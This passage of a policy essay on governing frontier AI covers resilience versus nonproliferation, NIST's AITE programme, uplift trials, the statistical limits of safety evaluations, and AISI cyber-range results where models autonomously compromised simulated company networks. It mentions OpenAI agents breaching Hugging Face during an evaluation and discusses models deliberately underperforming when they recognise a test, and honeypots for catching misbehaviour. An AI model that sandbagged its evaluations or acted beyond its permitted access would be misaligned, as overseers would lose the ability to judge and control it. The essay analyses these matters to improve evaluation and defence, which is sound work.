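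Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to deliberate misuse. An attacker and a company's marketing agency might both ask a model for a persuasive email to the company's employees, and the model can't distinguish between them. Training it to refuse would deny the email to honest customers as well as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most of the protection to come after the model has responded, from email filters, safer browsers and staff training or, for biological weapons, from checks on people who order dangerous materials. The argument is weaker for requests that have few innocent explanations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals can deter casual attackers, but do not want anyone to rely on them.

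They call the general approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. They call the alternative nonproliferation, which means limiting who may have powerful AI. They expect such limits to become harsher over time, because the techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. Limits would also leave a few companies in control, and a flaw in one company's model could then affect thousands of products, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A single leak or theft could defeat a restriction, but good defenses at a hospital, for example, make it safer regardless of who attacks.

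Their other objection is about legitimacy. They think a liberal state should not restrict people because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and they regard estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe as guesswork, since there is no record of similar events to learn from. Their view would rule out a release authority that blocks any model with an estimated 1% chance of causing disaster. But an official who allows a release without an estimate has still made a judgement about the risk.

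### What governments should be able to do

Narayanan and Kapoor want a better-informed government, and they support more compulsory reporting than one might expect from their reputation as sceptics. They first set out their position in 2025 and said more about testing in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

| Government capacity | Their position |
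|---|---|
| Technical experts in government | Support |
| Early-warning systems and compulsory reports of harmful incidents | Support |
| Transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems | Support |
| Regulators for particular industries, such as aviation or self-driving cars | Support, provided their rules are flexible |
| Voluntary testing of models before release | A mild measure that could help defenders if done well |
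| Export controls on chips | Listed among nonproliferation policies in 2025; called modest in 2026, but a poor way to stop dangerous abilities spreading |
| Surveillance of data centres where companies train models | Reject as increasingly impractical |
| Licences to build or distribute powerful models | Reject |
| A ban on open-weight models | Reject |
| One regulator in charge of all AI | Reject; they prefer several, ideally in competition |

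A government that does not license AI models can still regulate how companies use them. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of how American authorities handled self-driving cars, where the threat of losing a licence restrained companies. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, its more careful competitor. Such an authority can stop a dangerous use of AI, but it leaves the underlying model on the market.

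Most of the policies that "AI as Normal Technology" supports would help whether or not AI remains a normal technology. The paper acknowledges two exceptions, open-weight releases and dividing power among many regulators, either of which could make a superintelligence harder to control. It still recommends both, cautiously and "for now", and calls for governments to be more prepared to change course. Governments could do that only if someone were watching for signs that the theory had failed.

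### What an institute would measure

The essay offers principles rather than a detailed plan for an institute, but they imply a different programme of work from searching for dangerous abilities.

Much of that work would be on reliability. One success in many tries is enough to reveal a dangerous ability, but a hospital or an airline needs a model to succeed every time. If a model completes a task with probability *p*, its chance of completing *k* independent tasks without a mistake is

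*p*ᵏ

A model that succeeds at a task 95% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in twenty tries, but has only about a 36% chance of succeeding in all twenty. Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities would therefore count it as fully capable, but a travel agent would not let it handle customers' bookings unsupervised.

The tasks also have to resemble real work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that showed little about whether it could prepare a good legal filing. Narayanan and Kapoor think the only sure way to find out is to build the product and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. Such a trial is an uplift study of useful work, and it is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to give an AI one long, messy task and study closely what it does.

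AI companies already publish such exercises, but they choose what to reveal. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92 from a single prompt. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Without them, nobody outside Google could check how much the agents had copied. The five invited evaluators from universities, nonprofits and government to run such tests properly.

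A measure of adoption has to include how heavily people use a product. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figures are old, but they show that measured adoption depends heavily on what surveyors count. A minister who saw only the first number would have expected a much larger effect on the economy.

The main existing source on incidents is the AI Incident Database. Its contributors work from news reports, so they miss incidents that journalists never hear about or consider too dull to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that researchers know strikingly little about how attackers use AI. Compulsory reporting would fill some of that gap. An institute would also need usage figures, since a rise in accidents may only mean that more people are using the product.

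Measuring how well defences work is the task furthest from what AISI and CAISI mainly do. If criminals send 100,000 fraudulent emails, filters stop 98% of them, and 2% of the recipients of the rest are fooled, there are 40 victims. If a new model then writes emails that fool 4%, but better filters stop 99%, there are still 40 victims. Testers looking for a dangerous ability would show the emails to volunteers and report that the model had doubled the success rate. Staff measuring defences would report no change in harm, and could add that there would have been 80 victims without the better filters. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to be based on this balance between attack and defence in each field, not on the attacker's abilities alone.

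Counting victims works for fraud, where there are many fairly small losses, but not for an engineered pandemic, where the first data point could be the catastrophe. A drill is better for that risk. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the controls on materials. An institute that does this is running something very close to the tests that security agencies want.

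### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, the US government started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of ordinary performance testing (NIST, 2026). A NIST division separate from CAISI runs it.

Participation is voluntary and takes two forms. A data provider supplies a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. Anyone who accepts the rules may apply. NIST keeps the test data private because a model trained on the answers would get an inflated score. It treats both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that isn't secret, according to NIST's *AITE FAQ*.

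The programme opened with three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their size and scoring:

| Test | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Help control quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Examine variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognise public-safety emergencies | 3,000 | Detection cost, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

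The scores are meant to show developers how their models perform and to track the state of the art. NIST will publish them on a leaderboard with each model's name and a measure of uncertainty. With 10,000 independent trials, an error rate of 5% has a margin of about 0.4 percentage points either way, so the genome test can distinguish models with similar error rates. A good score is not a government endorsement, and NIST warns against expecting similar results on other data or tasks. It hopes to be able to generalise somewhat once there are hundreds of tests.

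AITE is far from that. It launched with results for a single open-source model, and its first phase will admit very few others. It also solves only part of the problem that concerns Narayanan and Kapoor. Secret test data would have stopped a developer from training on the answers, but it would not necessarily have exposed the flaw in the sepsis tool, whose designers had given it information that doctors would not have when it made a prediction.

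An earlier NIST programme, ARIA, came closer to their idea. It was to include field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people would use an AI product in realistic settings over several sessions. NIST reasoned that neither testing a model nor attacking it shows what happens when people use it regularly (Mintz, 2024).

### Common ground with *AI 2027*

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out in the same month as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It came from a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

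Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will remain a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the world would not be normal if such systems arrived and spread within a decade, but they disagree about whether that is likely. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median dates for its arrival between 2030 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would slow its arrival.

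On transparency, the statement would require developers of frontier AI to disclose their safety measures. It also calls for developers to explain in detail why they think their systems are safe, for independent auditors to evaluate systems during and at the end of training, and for stronger protection of whistleblowers and outside researchers. On government expertise, it supports technical staff who can track AI's abilities and spread, and a government role in evaluating models, especially where national security is at stake. None of these measures would let an official refuse a release, and the statement leaves open whether a developer could turn an auditor away.

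Both camps also want governments to watch for a company whose AI is rapidly improving itself in secret. This fits poorly with a programme that studies AI where it is used, because an institute that studied hospitals and offices would be the last to find out. It would need information from inside the labs to notice in time.

### The hacking objection

A hospital takes years to adopt a new technology, but a hacker can start using it on the day of release. This was a real problem by 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws on its own, some in decades-old code, and the Trump administration responded in early May by proposing compulsory vetting before release.

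In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) put the objection to Narayanan and Kapoor that month. He accepts their account of slow economic change, but thinks that AI develops dangers even its makers do not foresee, and that this would justify stopping companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their reply that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change. They said their argument about misuse had never depended on slow adoption, only on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan also admitted that the early internet had a bad period when 15-year-olds could take down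 major websites, and said they did not expect the transition to AI to be smooth either.

They also doubt that restriction would achieve much, because open-weight models are at most months behind the best closed ones, so holding back a release would delay the spread of its capabilities by months at most. For a longer delay, a government would have to license models and ban open weights, and they ask anyone who favours restrictions how far they would go. They would rather pay for AI-assisted security checks at schools, hospitals and power companies, and for rewards to people who report flaws. They say this work is neglected because the federal government finds it easier to issue an order to a few companies than to coordinate thousands of organisations.

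However, a few months' delay can help a great deal if defenders use the time. If hospitals repair 10% of their remaining weak systems each month, 53% are still exposed after six months, compared with 12% if they repair 30% a month. Delay therefore helps most in a country that has already invested in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They do not explain what should happen if a company declines testing or releases the model before the repairs are done.

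Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay opposed restrictions on hacking abilities "unless this offense-defense balance changes", and some officials now think it is changing. In September 2026 Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) also reported that software makers had released fixes at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan, though attacks may take longer to appear than fixes.

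The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was harder to fit into Kapoor and Narayanan's scheme, because it happened during an evaluation, before there was any product or adoption to measure. Their response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), looks for a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. By November they had founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They want resilience to become central, with alignment as one defence among many.

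They have added progress towards self-improving AI to the list of things to measure. In July, Narayanan had said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds unless something of this kind breaks it. The new organisation will test whether AI agents can do open-ended research, where nobody can check the answer automatically. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, and the group plans to repeat the exercise regularly with better models.

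## What a test result can prove for each job

Expert reviewers rejected the papers in STABL's first experiment, which showed that the group's agents could not do good open-ended research with the tools and instructions they had. A different team might have got better papers from the same models. An accepted paper would have been much easier to interpret, because it would have shown that the agents could do the work.

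*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) starts from the fact that a model's success in a test proves more than its failure. If a model breaks into a test network, defenders know it can do at least that much, but if it fails, the testers may just have used it badly. Barnett and Thiergart are both from MIRI, which wants to halt AI development, but people who disagree with MIRI can accept this reasoning.

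Their best example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks. Some involve buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write more data into a program's memory than it has room for. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of these. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, then connected the same model to better tools in a project called Naptime. With those tools, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Nobody had retrained the model, so it already had the ability during the first test.

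Successes also need careful interpretation. A model may have seen the answers in training, and NIST lists detecting this as an open question in AI measurement. Test tasks also only approximate real ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from any such set.

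### What sixty failures leave open

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a simulated network 60 times, and it fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If all 60 attempts fail, the test still cannot rule out a success rate of about 5%, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. At 5%, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed about 50 times, and one success might be enough.

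More generally, if testers make *n* attempts and all of them fail, an attacker who makes *m* attempts could still expect up to about 3*m*/*n* successes. To lower that limit to 0.1 for an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, the testers would need 30,000 failures in a row. They could run that many automated hacking tests, but not that many laboratory trials with volunteers.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the chance of success stays the same, that the grader notices every success, and that the attacker's target is no easier than the test network. Most importantly, it assumes that the attacker gets no more out of the model than the testers did. An attacker with tools as good as Project Naptime's could do far better than the bound. Running more tests would not help, because 30,000 attempts with poor tools only measure very precisely how the model performs with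 those tools.

Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle solve this problem for misuse by people, if they were better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. Testers can have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further in a dangerous skill. They lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. They can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a hostile state with its own specialists, whose skill outsiders can only guess at.

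In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations were missing important threats or failing to bring out dangerous abilities. They expected that bringing out these abilities might get easier as models relied less on special tools, but they were very unsure.

### Future models and autonomous systems

Companies want tests to warn them before a dangerous ability appears, so they look for a milder ability that they expect to come first. For example, a model might learn to find software flaws before it learns to exploit them. If it cannot yet find them, the company assumes it can safely keep training for a while.

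Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could go wrong. The gap between the two abilities may be so short that the dangerous one arrives before the next scheduled test, or both may arrive together and give no warning. A better elicitation method could make both appear together by suddenly improving a model's performance at each.

Surprises of this kind are more serious when the worry is an AI system acting on its own against its developer's wishes, because such a system could do damage during training or while only the developer's staff are using it. When the worry is misuse by customers, the developer can still test the finished model before selling it.

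Autonomous systems are also harder to test. A model may be better at using its own abilities than the testers are at bringing them out, and it may do badly on purpose if it recognises the test. Testers can try to bring out a hidden skill by training the model on examples of it, but they have no examples of attacks no human has thought of. They can also set up "honeypots", situations in which the model seems able to misbehave unnoticed. These can produce evidence of a problem, but good behaviour in them is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

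Barnett and Thiergart call these limits fundamental, but only for methods that judge a model by its observed behaviour. Researchers may be able to avoid some of them by looking inside the model. NIST treats as open the question of when a model's reasoning and internal activity give more reliable measurements than its outputs do.

### The proof each job requires

These limits do not affect the four jobs equally.

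| Job | What officials or citizens want to know | If the model succeeds at a dangerous task | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | What could an attacker do? | Usually enough reason to prepare | Little reason to relax, especially about hostile states |
| Release gating | Is serious harm unlikely enough? | Enough reason to demand safeguards or refuse release | One part of the case for release |
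| Treaty verification | Is the other side keeping the agreement? | Convincing if both sides can repeat the test | Convincing only if the doubting side could test properly |
| Public reassurance | How far should people trust this system? | A warning, if people believe the tester | Some comfort, if the tester would have published bad news |

A single success in a test is often enough for a threat assessment. If a model shuts down the pumps in a simulated waterworks, engineers can start repairing the flaw it used without knowing how often the attack would work. Even if the testers overestimated the danger, the waterworks will have fixed a flaw. But ministers also want to know what terrorists or rival states cannot do yet. To answer that, an adviser needs the same kind of evidence as an authority that wants to approve a release.

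A release authority needs reasons to think that a dangerous ability is absent, or that users cannot reach it. A failed test provides some. Suppose officials believe there is a 30% chance that a model has the ability, and that their testers would find it 80% of the time if it were there. If the testers find nothing, the probability falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

This reduction is useful, but 8% may still be far too high if the possible harm is a pandemic. The 80% is also hard to justify. Testers could check it by hiding a known ability in a model and seeing whether their colleagues find it, but abilities that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

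For treaty verification, a test result has to persuade a government that distrusts the testers. If Chinese officials announced that a Chinese model had been unable to complete a hacking test, American officials would wonder how hard the testers had tried to get it to succeed. Shared testing methods would help a little. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests from the network's government bodies. But China was not a founding member of the network, and shared methods cannot show that the tested model is the one in use.

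The doubting government would want its own experts to run the test with their best tools, which could reveal to a rival how good those tools are. The two sides would also need a way to identify the model, such as a digital fingerprint of its files. A model's success on a test is easier to agree on, because experts from both countries can watch the model repeat it. That would help with the Article XIII reviews in MIRI's draft treaty, where an unexpectedly strong result matters most.

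Most citizens cannot check a test, so how much a favourable report should reassure them depends on how likely the institute would be to give one to a dangerous model. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A favourable report from an institute that passes every safe model and 90% of dangerous ones should lower that estimate only to about 18%. If the institute passes only 10% of dangerous models, the same report should lower it to about 2%.

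AISI and CAISI test AI models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. But AISI and CAISI depend on the companies for access to models before release. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence so that people do not have to rely on faith in institutions.

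Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor 2026) contrasts this summer's hacking incidents with new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that others could check. Safety testers rarely have anything as conclusive to publish. They also have to keep current test questions secret, but an institute could publish its methods immediately and release questions when it stops using them.

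### How uplift studies work

A model that fails at a task alone may still help a person succeed at it. Researchers measure this uplift by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. If people chose for themselves, the more skilled or determined ones might all choose the model, and researchers could not tell whether the model had improved their results.

The word "uplift" causes confusion because organizations use it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers use it for any improvement in human performance, AISI uses it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next.

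CAISI is trying to make these studies more consistent. On 24 November 2026 it published draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it will take comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" is the federal government's new abbreviation for super intelligence. An earlier draft covered tests without human participants. Even for those, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Trials with people add other problems, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about them for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026). The main design choices concern the participants, the control group, the task and the outcome.

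**Participants.** Researchers first have to decide whose abilities they are worried about. A trial with biology students is poor evidence about trained virologists, who may gain less because they already know the steps, or more because they notice the model's mistakes. Experience with AI also matters, since a participant who asks bad questions will get little out of a good model. Motivation matters too, because a paid volunteer may give up on a task that a terrorist would keep working on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance.

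Uplift tests usually compare people who have an AI model with a control group that has only the internet, but search engines now include AI answers. People in the control group may also use a commercial model at home or get tips from friends in the other group. Suppose 10% of people can finish a task without AI and 20% can with it. If three in ten members of the control group secretly get the same help, 13% of that group will finish, and the measured uplift will be seven percentage points instead of ten.

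Another option is to compare two models. The private evaluator METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task. The design avoids the need to find people who don't use AI, but it measures only the improvement over the older model. Four successive improvements of that size would produce a tenfold speed-up, even if no single comparison looked alarming. A release authority would therefore also need a fixed baseline.

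Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they choose harmless work that needs similar skills. If they test only one step, they may miss the step at which most people fail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns against measuring only the part of a job that AI makes easier, such as writing a plan when the hard part is getting the experiment to work. A trial in a real laboratory avoids that mistake, but it is slow, and the developer may update the model before it ends. The guidelines therefore recommend using one version of the model throughout.

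**Outcome.** Researchers disagree about whether a test should aim to produce a number. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for describing in detail how AI changes people's work. After putting volunteers through a trial protocol, its researchers concluded that formal statistical tests did not make sense for uplift studies, partly because nobody was using the results for a "go/no-go" decision. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which is stricter than most fields use.

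Whether to use a statistical test depends on the job. Someone planning defences can learn a lot from a detailed account of where novices got stuck and how the model helped. One of the main reasons for avoiding a statistical test is that there is no go/no-go decision to make, and that reason doesn't apply to a release authority.

However, these trials need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% at the usual 0.05 significance level, researchers need about 200 people in each group. At the 0.005 level, they need about 330. With 20 in each group, they might see two people succeed without AI and four with it. The 95% confidence interval would then run from a 12-point fall in the success rate to a 32-point rise, so the trial could not distinguish a useless model from a very dangerous one. An official who reads only that the trial "found no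 significant uplift" could easily take it as good news. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to state clearly what a small sample can and cannot show.

### Why a release gate can still make sense

Supporters of release gating can accept all these limits and reply that somebody still has to decide whether to release a model. Without a gate, the developer decides on the same incomplete evidence and has a product to sell. Drug regulators also approve drugs without proof of safety. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Regulators may approve the drug anyway and watch for problems. This approach is harder to apply to AI because attackers search deliberately for rare failures, while patients encounter a drug's rare side effects only by chance.

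One remedy is to act well before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose an attack on a company has ten steps, and a model that can complete all ten would be dangerous. Suppose also that better tools might take a model two steps further than the testers got, and that new models gain half a step a month. If the testers return every four months, they need a margin of four steps, two for better tools and two for new models, so the authority should demand stronger protection once a model completes six. With monthly tests, it could wait until seven or eight. The margin would be too small if progress came in a jump, as Barnett and Thiergart fear it may.

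Barnett and Thiergart recommend conservative "red lines". If a model crosses one, the developer should stop development until it can make a more principled case for safety. They expect developers to face pressure to find a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science of testing is too immature to justify stopping. An authority that sets its safety margin in advance can better resist that pressure.

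Repeated tests help most when different people run them. In the earlier example, one test that found nothing reduced the chance of a dangerous ability from 30% to 8%. If three teams each had an 80% chance of finding the ability and worked independently, three tests that found nothing would reduce it to about 0.3%. If the teams all used the same tools and overlooked the same method, the second and third tests would add almost nothing. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that outsiders test first, the developer tests next, and the outsiders then review the developer's work and test again. The outsiders would need the same access to the model as the developer.

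A safety case lets the authority consider more than the model's failures. The developer can argue that even if the model has a dangerous ability, customers will not get enough chances to use it. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them fail. If the company bans an account after 20 suspicious requests, the formula 3*m*/*n* (here 3 × 20 / 1,000) gives an attacker with one account at most about a 6% chance of success. The company would also have to show that it can spot suspicious requests and stop the same person from opening 50 accounts, and inspectors can check both claims.

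Monitoring after release can correct some of the remaining mistakes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends monitoring AI agents for unexpected activity, shutting down unwanted actions and notifying the government. The practices are voluntary and mainly concern agents in training and testing, but they may also apply to companies that deploy agents. A release authority could make similar monitoring a condition of its permission, and withdraw it if the reports showed problems.

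This works best for a model that runs on the developer's own computers and that ordinary criminals might misuse. It works much less well against a hostile state that can steal the model, or for an open-weight model, whose developer cannot ban accounts or count attempts.

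## What government tests of frontier models have found

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its staff first questioned chatbots, then set short puzzles, and later built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack. In 2026, AISI recorded a series of successes, the easiest test results to interpret, on ranges that simulate company networks.

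### The first simulated company

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. No model could solve AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests one skill, and a real intruder has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence.

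AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test the whole sequence. It has 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that they would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with more money could probably get further.

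The network was an easy target because it had no security staff and lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the equipment, so the test showed little about its skill with that equipment.

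In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Chance alone could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. With ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished that test before.

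These tests mainly helped to assess threats, but they also gave the public an independent check on Anthropic's claim that the model was too dangerous for general release. Anthropic had also started an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's results show that the model could carry out a long attack without help, but they don't settle how dangerous it was.

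AISI responded by urging organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs. It also started building harder ranges because it expected undefended networks to become too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

### Zero Energy

The technology news site The Decoder reported that by the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones. AISI's hardest replacement for it, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

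Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate from one another. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The testers planted a chain of weaknesses in AISI's earlier ranges but none in this one, because the purpose, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to see whether a model could find its own way through a network whose security design had been reviewed by experts.

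A model started on a computer connected to the network, without a password for any company account. The testers gave it no guidance beyond its goal, which was to gain control of the research systems by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved the range in every completed run. The table lists this result alongside the earlier ones.

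| Range | Model | Runs in which the model finished the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
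| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

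A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of twelve successes in a row is *p*¹², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 78%, so the true rate is probably above 78%. For GPT-6 Astra the same calculation gives 76%, but only for completed runs. The rate over all runs could be lower if some stopped because the model was making no progress. The success rates can't show which of the two models is the better hacker. The times and costs are more useful, since the newer model was nearly three times as fast.

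AISI also noted that, to win, the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. The behavior makes it harder to dismiss the result as the models repeating known attacks from their training data.

### How far the result applies to real companies

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Testing this way is right for threat assessment, because someone who stole a model could try to remove its safeguards. Officials judging a public release would also need to know how well those safeguards work.

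The network had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system responded to signs of an attack. Suppose a security team had a 10% chance of noticing and expelling an intruder in each hour. An attack lasting *t* hours would then avoid expulsion with probability 0.9ᵗ, which is about 1% for GPT-6 Astra's median run, 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra's, and 57% for the fastest run. The 10% is invented, and a careful attacker would be harder to notice, but the example shows why a faster model is more dangerous even if an older one also succeeds every time.

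A router setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, as *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains. The result is therefore better evidence about an intruder who has already got past the outer defences. Many attacks on real companies start from that position, using a stolen password or an infected laptop.

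AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own computers, while most organisations now rely partly on cloud services.

In other ways, the range may have been harder than a real network, because it had no real users to make mistakes and no neglected old systems. AISI also thinks the models might have done better with improved tools, a larger budget or a person guiding them. AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

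AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release. OpenAI launched the model that month and rated its cyber ability "Critical", its rating for the most dangerous abilities. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks for them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes fairly close to the second, though the goal was narrow and nobody was defending the target. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's rating. OpenAI could take those results into account, but it still made the decision to release the model.

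The NCSC gave the clearest response, calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" on the day AISI published it and telling organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice to technical staff as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours. 정's *오픈AI 최신 모델, 홀로 가상 기업망 뚫었다...비용은 단돈 50달러* (2026) reports that the NCSC also judged the latest models able to break into some company networks unaided, given companies' actual defences. This is how threat assessment should work, although getting thousands of organisations to follow advice is much harder than publishing it.

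Over two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute had several frontier models search a test copy of the institute's research platform for security flaws. The models helped them find one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The institute fixed that flaw and several others.

### How fast the models are improving

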